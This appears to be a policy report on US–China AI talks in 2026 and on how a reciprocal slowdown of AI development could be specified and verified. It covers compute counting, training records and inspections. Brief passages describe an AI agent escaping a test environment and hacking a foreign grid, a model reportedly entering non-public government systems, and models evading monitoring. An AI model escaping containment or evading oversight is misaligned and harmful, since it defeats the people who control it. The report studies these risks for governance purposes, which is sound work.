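The American government did not want a slowdown either. The News International reported that, the day after Amodei's September essay, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI, wins". On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, just before his summit with Xi, he called the Department of Justice "our guardrail" and wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", which he said was also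 China's position.

Later that day Xi stood next to Trump and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI under human control. Xi was repeating a phrase from his own initiative of October 2023, though Roytburg thought he was echoing the previous day's speeches at the UN. Xi's statement neither confirmed nor contradicted Trump's claim about China's position. Trump had a reason to make that claim, because critics at home would find it harder to blame him for racing if Beijing also wanted no limits.

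The US administration was willing to discuss smaller steps. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, and Amodei credited the White House with encouraging companies to accept outside evaluators. But between September and December the administration did not offer to slow American development if China did the same. Guo could dismiss an executive's essay in a few sentences without diplomatic consequences. If an American president proposed equal limits, inspections on both sides and some relief from the chip controls, Xi would have to accept, refuse or make a counteroffer. Any of those responses would reveal more about China's position than all of its replies that autumn.

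## The US–China AI dialogue and the Shenzhen meeting, 2026

Washington talked to Beijing about AI in 2026 but offered no slowdown. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By December the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to the Americans, the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

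### Beijing, May: an agreement to talk

The first summit produced no joint text on AI, although observers had been watching for a signed one, as The Next Web noted. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and poultry among the results but does not mention AI. Trump said afterwards that he had raised AI guardrails, a loose term for safety rules, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

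The Wire China reported that the two sides agreed to hold further talks between governments. It also relayed unconfirmed American reports that the summit agenda had included three AI topics: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower purpose on CNBC. He said the talks would look for best practices to keep non-state actors from obtaining powerful models, Semafor reported.

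Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists would restrict China more than the United States, although it looks like the easiest subject for two rivals because neither gains from an attack and neither would have to stop training. The leading American companies mostly sell access to models that stay on their own servers, so they can refuse a suspicious customer. Developers of open models, which China promotes, cannot do this. If Beijing took Bessent's aim seriously, it would have to hold back its most capable open models.

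### New York, September: AI joins the trade talks

On 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. The meeting was about trade, but the teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Diplomats and security officials from both countries had already discussed AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva in May 2024.

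He Lifeng, a vice-premier, ranks well above the foreign ministry official who led the Chinese side in Geneva. He Lifeng and Bessent also deal with the wider economic relationship, so they are better placed than diplomats to trade safety measures for relief from chip controls. But neither is in charge of armed forces or an AI safety institute, and a dispute over tariffs could easily interrupt their talks, as arms sales to Taiwan interrupted the arms control talks in 2024.

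In New York, the United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but thought narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks might be possible.

### Washington: one agreement under two names

On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also." He did not expect the summit to produce any moves towards guardrails, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). A few hours later, Roytburg reported, Xi said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to "ensure that development of AI is always under human control".

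The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) presented this as Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The two leaders did differ in tone, but Xi's sentence contains no specific safeguard. He was slightly more specific in his meeting with Trump, saying that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". That proposal concerns how people use AI and does not cover the pace of development.

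The US and Chinese governments published their accounts of the results within a day of each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, and they match almost clause for clause.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
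| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The difference in names matters less than it appears to, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The American title does not mean that the governments had agreed to discuss systems far beyond human ability. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but China's announcement and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) both used "AI". Either Beijing ignored the agreement on terminology within a day, or the White House claimed an agreement that China had not made. Both possibilities are reasons for caution about later American descriptions of what Xi agreed to.

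Both governments called the November meeting the "next" exchange, which suggests they counted the New York talks as the first. The evidence for the dialogue and the channel is strong, because each government announced them separately in nearly the same words.

The two announcements also help to test Trump's claim about China's position. Beijing agreed to a new channel that week, so it was willing to go beyond the status quo, as was Trump's government. Trump may have been right about limits on development, since neither announcement mentions any. He had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media had called similar warnings a trick to help the United States. Leaders who suspect the other side of using safety concerns to gain an advantage can still agree to exchange warnings, because doing so does not slow either side's development.

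CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications. It found no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. On 28 September, Beijing described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). That description is consistent with Beijing seeing the talks as a way to develop AI as much as to contain it.

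### How an incident channel would work

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment and breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity company. A working channel would need five steps:

1. The American company notices the escape and works out where the agent has gone.
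2. The company tells the American government.
3. An official decides that the incident is serious enough to report to China.
4. The official sends an alert to a Chinese office that has somebody on duty with the authority to act on it.
5. The Chinese government compares the alert with what its own defenders can see, and the two sides try to stop the agent.

Bessent said either side should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. But public statements do not specify what counts as serious, who would staff the alert channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

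In a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union were more specific about what they had to report. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war, and of any unidentified objects their warning systems detected.

Deciding which AI incidents to report is harder. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's personal records. A breach of a foreign government's computers sounds serious, but this one apparently did little harm and did not affect China. One official might report it because the same model could reach a Chinese network next, while another might see no reason to. A low reporting threshold would bring the receiving office many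 trivial alerts, but a high one might leave it uninformed until the damage was done.

EconoTimes summarises an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the political scientist Christopher LaRoche, who worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. An alert would help only as far as the recipient believed it. Suppose Chinese officials think that 10 in every 100 intrusions by American AI agents are accidents and 90 are deliberate. They expect Washington to send an alert after every accident, but also to falsely report one attack in five as an accident to avoid retaliation. For every 100 intrusions, they would then expect 28 alerts, 10 genuine and 18 false, so an alert would raise their estimate of the chance that an intrusion was an accident from 10% to only about 36%.

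Technical evidence could change that. If the United States also handed over the agent's activity logs and a way to shut it down, and an attacker would do this in only one case in 50, the probability that the incident was an accident would rise to about 85%. But such evidence might expose how an American company builds its agents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the two countries begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details, but warned that distrust could hinder even those.

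A channel could also make a misunderstanding worse if companies are slow to detect escaped agents or reluctant to report them. Once the channel exists, officials who find an intruder and have received no alert may conclude that the attack is deliberate, although the company responsible may not have noticed that its agent is missing.

A crisis channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders have often withheld contact in a crisis when they were displeased, which is when the Americans most want it. An AI channel would be much less useful if Beijing could switch it off after the next arms sale to Taiwan.

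Even a good channel would reveal little about whether either country was holding back its frontier models. Each government would choose which accidents to report, and a laboratory could train a much stronger model without having an accident. The channel would help a slowdown more indirectly, by teaching officials whom to call and how honest the other side tends to be. A series of alarming incidents might also change leaders' minds about the danger.

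### The November round

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary did not list testing or human judgement among the subjects.

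Exchanging testing methods would be a small but useful step towards verification. If each government knew how the other measures a model's ability to hack, for example, they could at least discuss the same measure. But they could exchange methods without sharing results, and Bessent did not propose that either side test the other's models.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. EconoTimes reported that neither government had announced a date for it as of 17 November, and neither appears to have published an account of a separate meeting since. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. Alternatively, officials may have met without publicity or postponed the round. If they did meet, they do not seem to have announced any agreement on thresholds or staffing, the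 obvious next tasks.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. But three days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, who thought the leaders might prefer to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, and build trust from there.

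Bessent described the most specific AI result on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview. In the first, the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". In the second, both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

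An army makes thousands of small decisions in a day of fighting, such as where to send a supply truck or which drone should follow a vehicle. The first version would require a human to take part in every one that involves AI. Under the second, a general's order to start an offensive would be enough, and AI could then choose every target. A swarm of armed drones that nobody can recall would also satisfy the second version, because a commander launches it. If the swarm's mission were too small to count as "major", the second version would not apply.

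Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". Read narrowly, the terms would require little of either country, since few governments want software to start a war on its own. A stronger reading would make this one of the broadest limits on military AI that China has accepted, going well beyond the 2024 Lima agreement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

China published no such commitment in its main account of the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has a single sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He did not mention military decisions. Xinhua attributes this statement only to Xi, while it says the two leaders "agreed" on a plan to develop the overall relationship.

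The omission does not prove that Bessent invented the understanding. China's account of the Lima meeting also left out military AI, even though the American account had echoed China's own wording on the subject. In September 2026, China's ambassador told the Security Council that humans should always have the final decision-making power over military AI. Xi could have agreed with Trump along those lines without thinking he was making a new promise. Most likely, the leaders exchanged general remarks about human control and Bessent described them in more definite terms. He also had a reason to make the trip look productive, and he called the understanding one of its major achievements.

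The American side has published little in writing. The White House issued fact sheets after the summits in Beijing and Washington, but does not appear to have issued one for Shenzhen. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) advertises an interview Trump gave to Fox News from Shenzhen, in which superintelligence was one of the topics, but the interview is not a record of what the two governments agreed. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

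Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen the same day. Scripps News reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) that the three leaders announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks. Bessent attributed the understanding on military AI only to Trump and Xi, so it does not include Russia, which has opposed new rules on autonomous weapons more firmly than China has.

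### Where "minimum guardrails" came from

Some reports said the Shenzhen meeting also produced an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an interview Trump gave to NBC on the day of the meeting. Reuters reported the same remark, and B.T.'s *Trump* (2026) carries it in Danish. In both versions, Trump said he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails. When the interviewer asked what that meant, he said they had not got into definitions.

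The headline therefore makes the conversation sound more formal than it was. The two leaders agreed that some minimum would be good, but not on what it should be. Xi's published remarks do not contain the phrase, and Trump also said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

Still, Trump had moved a little between September, when he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and November, when he said that some guardrails would be good. This may matter more for a future agreement than anything China did in Shenzhen, because Beijing cannot accept an American offer unless a president is willing to make one, and Xi only repeated what he had been saying since 2023.

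### What the results commit each side to

The year's four results differ in how firm they are, and none of them limits the development of AI.

| Result | Whom does it bind? | What does it limit? | On what condition? | How can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | Both governments, politically | Nothing; a promise to talk | None published | By turning up |
| Incident channel, September | Both governments, politically | Nothing; a promise to set up a way to warn | None published | Partly, when it detects an incident itself |
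| "Minimum guardrails", November | Nobody | Nothing yet defined | None | There is nothing to check |
| Human involvement in major military operations, November | The United States, on Bessent's word; China, if his account is right | A use of AI | None published | It cannot, beyond trusting the other's word |

The incident channel is the most promising of these, even though it restrains neither side. Each government could partly check, without inspectors, whether the other was using it honestly. If an American AI agent turns up on a Chinese server and no alert follows, Chinese officials learn that the Americans either did not know or did not tell them. Each side could also share more when the other does and less when it does not. A slowdown would need the same checking and reciprocity, with far more at stake.

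The understanding on military decisions remains an American claim unless China confirms it. A sentence in both governments' accounts, as in Lima, would make it a shared political commitment, and Beijing would give up little by agreeing to one if Xi meant the weaker version. Continued silence would suggest that China either never accepted Bessent's wording or does not want other countries to hold it to that wording.

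The next opportunity was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time that year. Reuters reported that they would discuss tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027. Neither government had announced an AI item by early December. The two sides had agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the missing rules for the incident channel would fit in that plan.

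## What a reciprocal slowdown would have to specify and how it could be checked

The AI dialogue that China and the United States opened in 2026 does not cover the pace of development. If an American president offered Beijing a reciprocal slowdown, negotiators would have to decide what "reciprocal" means while one country is ahead. It could mean that both stop, that both slow by the same proportion, or that both stay within the same limit. Each version would leave China in a different position.

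### Equal terms, unequal starting points

Suppose an index of AI capability puts the best American model at 100 and the best Chinese model at 97, and both countries gain one point a month. China is three points behind, or three months, because it would take that long to reach the current American level. The table shows where each country would stand six months into different agreements.

| Agreement | United States | China | Gap in points | Gap in months |
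|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 106 | 103 | 3 | 3 |
| Joint halt | 100 | 97 | 3 | Frozen; 3 again once work resumes |
| Both halve their speed | 103 | 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Shared ceiling at 100 | 100 | 100, since month three | 0 | 0 |

The United States would prefer either of the middle two. A Chinese general would notice that halving both speeds makes each new American capability arrive six months before the Chinese equivalent instead of three, even though the sacrifice looks equal. China would prefer the ceiling. American senators would object that the United States had to stop on the first day while China gave up nothing for three months, and that the two countries would be level if the deal later collapsed and the race restarted.

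One compromise would be a ceiling at 103, which would let American developers work for another three months and Chinese developers for another six. Another would be to set the ceiling at 100 and limit whoever is below it to half speed, in which case China would take six months to catch up.

A government's choice also depends on what it fears most. Halving the speed of AI development only delays dangerous systems, while a halt or a ceiling prevents them from being built while it lasts. A leader worried mainly about losing control of AI might accept parity with China to get a ceiling, but one worried mainly about China would not.

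The example is close to one current estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, so a seven-month lag corresponds to about eight points. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record.

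These figures measure different things, and the choice between them would matter in a negotiation. Under a shared ceiling, the United States would wait three months for China to catch up by Raschka's figure, or seven by Epoch AI's average. Both figures probably understate the American lead, because American companies hold back some of their strongest models. If the gap closed, a halt, a slowdown and a ceiling would all affect both countries alike, which would remove most of this argument.

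The example also assumes that China would keep gaining a point a month whatever the Americans did. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's home-grown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. If 40% of China's monthly gain came from American sources and ended when the Americans stopped, China would need five months to catch up instead of three. American negotiators would therefore want an agreement to cover distillation as well as training.

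### Waiting periods and capability ceilings

None of the American proposals of November 2026 was a draft treaty, but two of them could be turned into treaty terms.

In his second essay, Amodei proposed that a company that has built a significantly more capable model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to stop AI from building its own successors faster than people can follow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reported that Anthropic had adopted a wait of only 14 days, which Amodei said the company might extend.

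The phrase "significantly more capable" would be difficult to define in a treaty. If it meant more capable than any other model, only the leader would ever have to wait. A Chinese model that matched a three-month-old American one would be exempt, and China would gain on the United States until they were level. If it meant more capable than the country's own previous best, both countries would wait equally often, but a wait would set a company back more if AI did more of its research. METR, which has access to Anthropic's work, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If Chinese developers get less help than that, a wait of the same length would set them back less.

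Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much delay these measures would cause. They assumed, generously by their own account, that the waiting period started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
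| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next big training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. This complicates verification, because a rival has some chance of noticing when a huge training run starts but almost none of noticing which model a company's engineers are using at a given time.

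In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued instead for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to those that did not.

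They suggested measuring perplexity, which Pachocki (2026) had proposed a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and improving to one in four lowers it to 4. (Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss.) A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum allowed perplexity.

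This has some appeal as a treaty term because inspectors could bring a text that no developer had seen, run the model on it and leave with a single number. They would need to agree on the text, since a model trained mainly on Chinese would do worse on an English novel. But even a single number is sensitive. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's scores would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, and OpenAI published them only because it considered shared safety measures urgent.

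Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. It covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not cover reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the capability scores that Kaplan cited:

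| OpenAI model | Capability score | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | Almost the same as o1 |
| o1 | 142.5 | Almost the same as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Better than o3 |
| o3 | 149 | Worse than GPT-4.5 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan's second objection was that a developer could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. The third was that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays another worry from Anthropic, that developers would spend the time finding better ways to train.

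Ivanov quantified the first objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If that also held for closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

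A perplexity ceiling would therefore not give China the parity expected from a true capability ceiling. In the example, if half of each country's monthly gain comes from pretraining, the United States, which is at the limit, gains only half a point a month. China gains a full point a month until its pretraining catches up, which takes three months. At that point the United States scores 101.5 and China 100. From then on both gain half a point a month, so China has halved the gap in points but is still three months behind.

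Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. That list is sensible between American companies, but between rival states each additional measure closes a loophole while requiring inspectors to see more.

Another option is to limit what goes into building a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI, propose an agreement led by Washington and Beijing that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe AI. Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence. But a developer with better methods can build a better model with the same computing power, so even this cap would probably preserve part of the American lead at first. It would also become less effective as developers learned to do more with less computing power,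 unless the two governments kept lowering it.

### Chip controls: an unequal burden or something to trade

In November 2026 the United States tightened its chip controls by requiring licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Such data centres had let Chinese developers rent hardware they could not import. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the controls, together with a crackdown on distillation, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

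Beijing has opposed such controls since before it had a general position on AI governance, and its complaint would be stronger under a slowdown, because the controls would restrain China beyond the limits it had agreed to. Suppose the controls cut China's progress in the example from 1 point a month to 0.8, and both countries then agree to halve their speed. The United States gains 0.5 points a month and China 0.4. After a year the gap has grown from 3 points to 4.2, although both countries have kept to the agreement.

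According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If both countries switched off half their chips, the United States would still have about seven times as much computing power as China.

Americans who support the controls draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American side at the Geneva talks in 2024 and later joined Anthropic, told the Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic argued in its paper on 2028 that tighter enforcement could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this lead would help engage Chinese experts on safety. The reasoning is that a government that cannot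 win a race has more reason to call it off, and that relief from the controls is the most valuable thing the United States could offer in return.

The first half of that argument is doubtful, because a country far behind may decide that it can't risk stopping, as Roussel and colleagues' model of a leader and a laggard implies. The second half is better, but leverage is useful only to a government prepared to give it up. Amodei would keep the controls, and Mowshowitz notes that in his second essay Amodei asks Congress to pass three bills on them. A president can loosen a regulation during a negotiation, but loosening a law would take a vote in Congress, and Chinese negotiators would know that.

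Under a shared ceiling, the controls would only delay parity. China in the example would reach a ceiling of 100 after three and three-quarter months instead of three. Once both countries were at the ceiling, extra chips would let China serve more customers but not build a stronger permitted model, so Washington could sell them at less risk. The remaining danger, which arms controllers call breakout, is that China would have more chips with which to race if the agreement collapsed. The United States could reduce that danger by releasing chips in stages, after each successful round of inspections, or by selling access to computing power that it could cut off, though China would probably dislike the second option.

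### What inspectors could see

Cheating has to be detected quickly. If one country stopped while the other secretly kept gaining a point a month, a check that took a year would reveal the cheating only after the cheater had gained 12 points. The main verification methods differ in what they would detect and in how much each country would have to reveal.

| Means | What it detects | What it misses | How intrusive | How ready |
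|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Stocks large enough for major training runs | Smuggled or undeclared chips; what anyone uses them for | Moderate: sales and factory records, counts on site | Records exist, but no register that both countries share |
| Monitoring data centres from outside | Large sites, through satellite images, power use and heat | Small or disguised sites; the difference between training a model and running one | Low | In use today |
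| Records of training runs | The size and length of declared runs | Runs that nobody recorded; forged records | High: they may reveal methods | Possible inside one company; at the research stage between rivals |
| On-site inspection | False declarations about a known site | Sites that inspectors do not know about | Very high | Routine for some weapons, untried for AI between rivals |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and the intentions behind them | Anything insiders keep quiet about | Low on paper, but governments dislike it | Possible now, at great personal risk |

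The arithmetic behind chip counting is simple. Multiply the number of chips by the operations each can perform in a second, by the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and by the number of seconds. Meta reported that it trained its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024 on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 40% of their top speed. Nvidia rates the chip at about 989 trillion operations a second for this kind of work. The cluster could therefore perform

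16,384 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.6 × 10²³ operations a day.

Meta put the total computation for training the model at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take about 68 days at that rate. An inspector who knew the number of chips and how long they had been running could calculate the maximum amount of training computation they could have done, without examining the model.

By the same calculation, a developer with a year to spare would need only about 3,000 of these chips for the same total, which would be much harder to find. That matters less for today's frontier models, which need far more computing power than Meta's model did, but it means a limit has to apply to fairly small clusters. A register would also go out of date quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter is doubling about every nine months. If the total stock grows at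 the same rate, a nine-month-old count misses half of it.

Export controls on chips make it harder to count the chips China has. American companies know roughly where their own chips went, apart from smuggled ones, but their records do not include chips made by Huawei. The more the controls push China towards its own suppliers, the less Washington can learn from these records and the more it would depend on inspectors in Chinese factories. Few factories in China or elsewhere can make advanced chips, so they would be a good place to count the chips if Beijing allowed it.

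A more basic difficulty with monitoring from outside is that the same building can train a new model or answer customers' questions. A big pretraining run ties thousands of chips closely together for weeks, and inspectors with access to a site's network might recognise the pattern. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because the model spends much of its time producing answers for a grader, which looks a lot like ordinary use from outside. If Kaplan is right that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, the limit would also make their training harder to detect.

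Training records could help inspectors check compliance. A developer would save copies of a model at intervals, along with the data used between them. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training and check that they got the same result. A developer that had trained a different model could not easily produce records that passed this check. But the data and training code are among a company's most valuable secrets, so the repeat run would have to take place on sealed computers that both sides trusted and that reported only whether the results matched. Nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a determined state's attempts to defeat it. The records also would not reveal training on an undeclared cluster.

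Inspectors on site would learn the most. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have roughly the access of an employee, and METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research shows what they can find out. An agreement to halve the pace of development would need this kind of evidence, since satellite images cannot show how fast a laboratory is improving its models. But METR is American, and Anthropic refuses even to sell its models to companies under majority Chinese ownership, so it is hard to imagine it giving a Chinese official the same access. Chinese laboratories would be no more willing to admit an American. A halt or a ceiling would be easier to inspect because a breach would be a single large event, such as a forbidden training run, which inspectors could recognise without following daily research.

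Whistleblowers can reveal secret projects that the other methods miss. If 200 people work on a secret project and each has a 1% chance of telling the other side in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people it is 18%. These odds are illustrative, and the real ones would be lower because an engineer in either country who revealed a secret state project to foreigners could expect a long prison sentence. The odds would also fall over time, because a government will need fewer people to run a secret project as AI takes over more of the research.

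Several of these methods would have to work together. An undeclared cluster needs chips, electricity and staff, so a state that wanted to hide one would have to evade a factory count and deceive both satellite analysts and its own employees. This makes the methods a reasonable basis for policing very large training runs, but they are poorly suited to policing a waiting period, because a company can break one without buying any chips.

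### What China has said about verification

China's official texts on AI contain little about letting other countries check its work. The Global AI Governance Initiative calls for systems that others can review but does not specify whether "others" includes foreigners, and the Action Plan's mutual recognition of safety assessments depends on trust in the tester. Neither document offers foreign inspectors access to laboratories or data centres, nor do the position papers on military AI or the published aims of WAICO. However, none of these texts rejects inspection of frontier AI, and officials may have said more in closed talks.

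Chinese officials have objected to an American proposal to fit exported chips with tracking. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for such tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The objection was to a device that one country would install in another's computers for its own purposes. It doesn't show how Beijing would respond to devices that both sides had designed and that American data centres also had to install.

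Chinese scholars have been more positive. Those who signed the IDAIS statements in Venice and Shanghai supported both research on verification between states and red lines that others could verify, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI proposed an international network of testers. A Fudan University analysis of the pause Anthropic suggested in June 2026 accurately describes it as a synchronised suspension that would depend on effective verification and on both China and the United States taking part. The analysis treats the proposal mainly as part of Anthropic's long effort to build a safety narrative for itself, though it does not dismiss those conditions as unworkable.

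China has accepted foreign inspectors in other fields. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they visit Chinese chemical plants, which also have commercial secrets to protect. The inspectors work for an international organisation and visit American plants under the same rules. An AI agreement would probably need a similar arrangement, since neither country would want the other's officials in its laboratories.

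The bilateral dialogue would be a good place to find out what China would accept. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use it to prepare verification measures jointly with China and to write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. The two sides could practise verification without exposing any secrets, because Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo are both available to download. Chinese and American testers could each measure both models on the same unpublished text and check whether their results match.

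## Arguments over whether China would slow down if the United States did

Good inspections would be useless if Chinese leaders would not accept a slowdown on any terms. They have not said publicly whether they would agree to one in return for comparable American limits, so analysts infer the answer from what China has signed, refused and built. Some think China would probably join, others expect it to refuse or cheat, and others think its leaders have had little reason so far to consider the question.

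### The case that China would join

The optimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. China's leaders regard loss of control of AI as a real risk.
2. They have accepted limits on AI when the other side accepted the same limits.
3. A slowdown that each side could check would serve their interests.
4. They would therefore join one.

In *America First Meets Safety First* (April 2025), Miles Brundage and Grace Werner urged Trump to strike an AI deal with China. MIRI later collected much of the evidence that Chinese leaders want to coordinate. Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz gave the most developed account of China's motive in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

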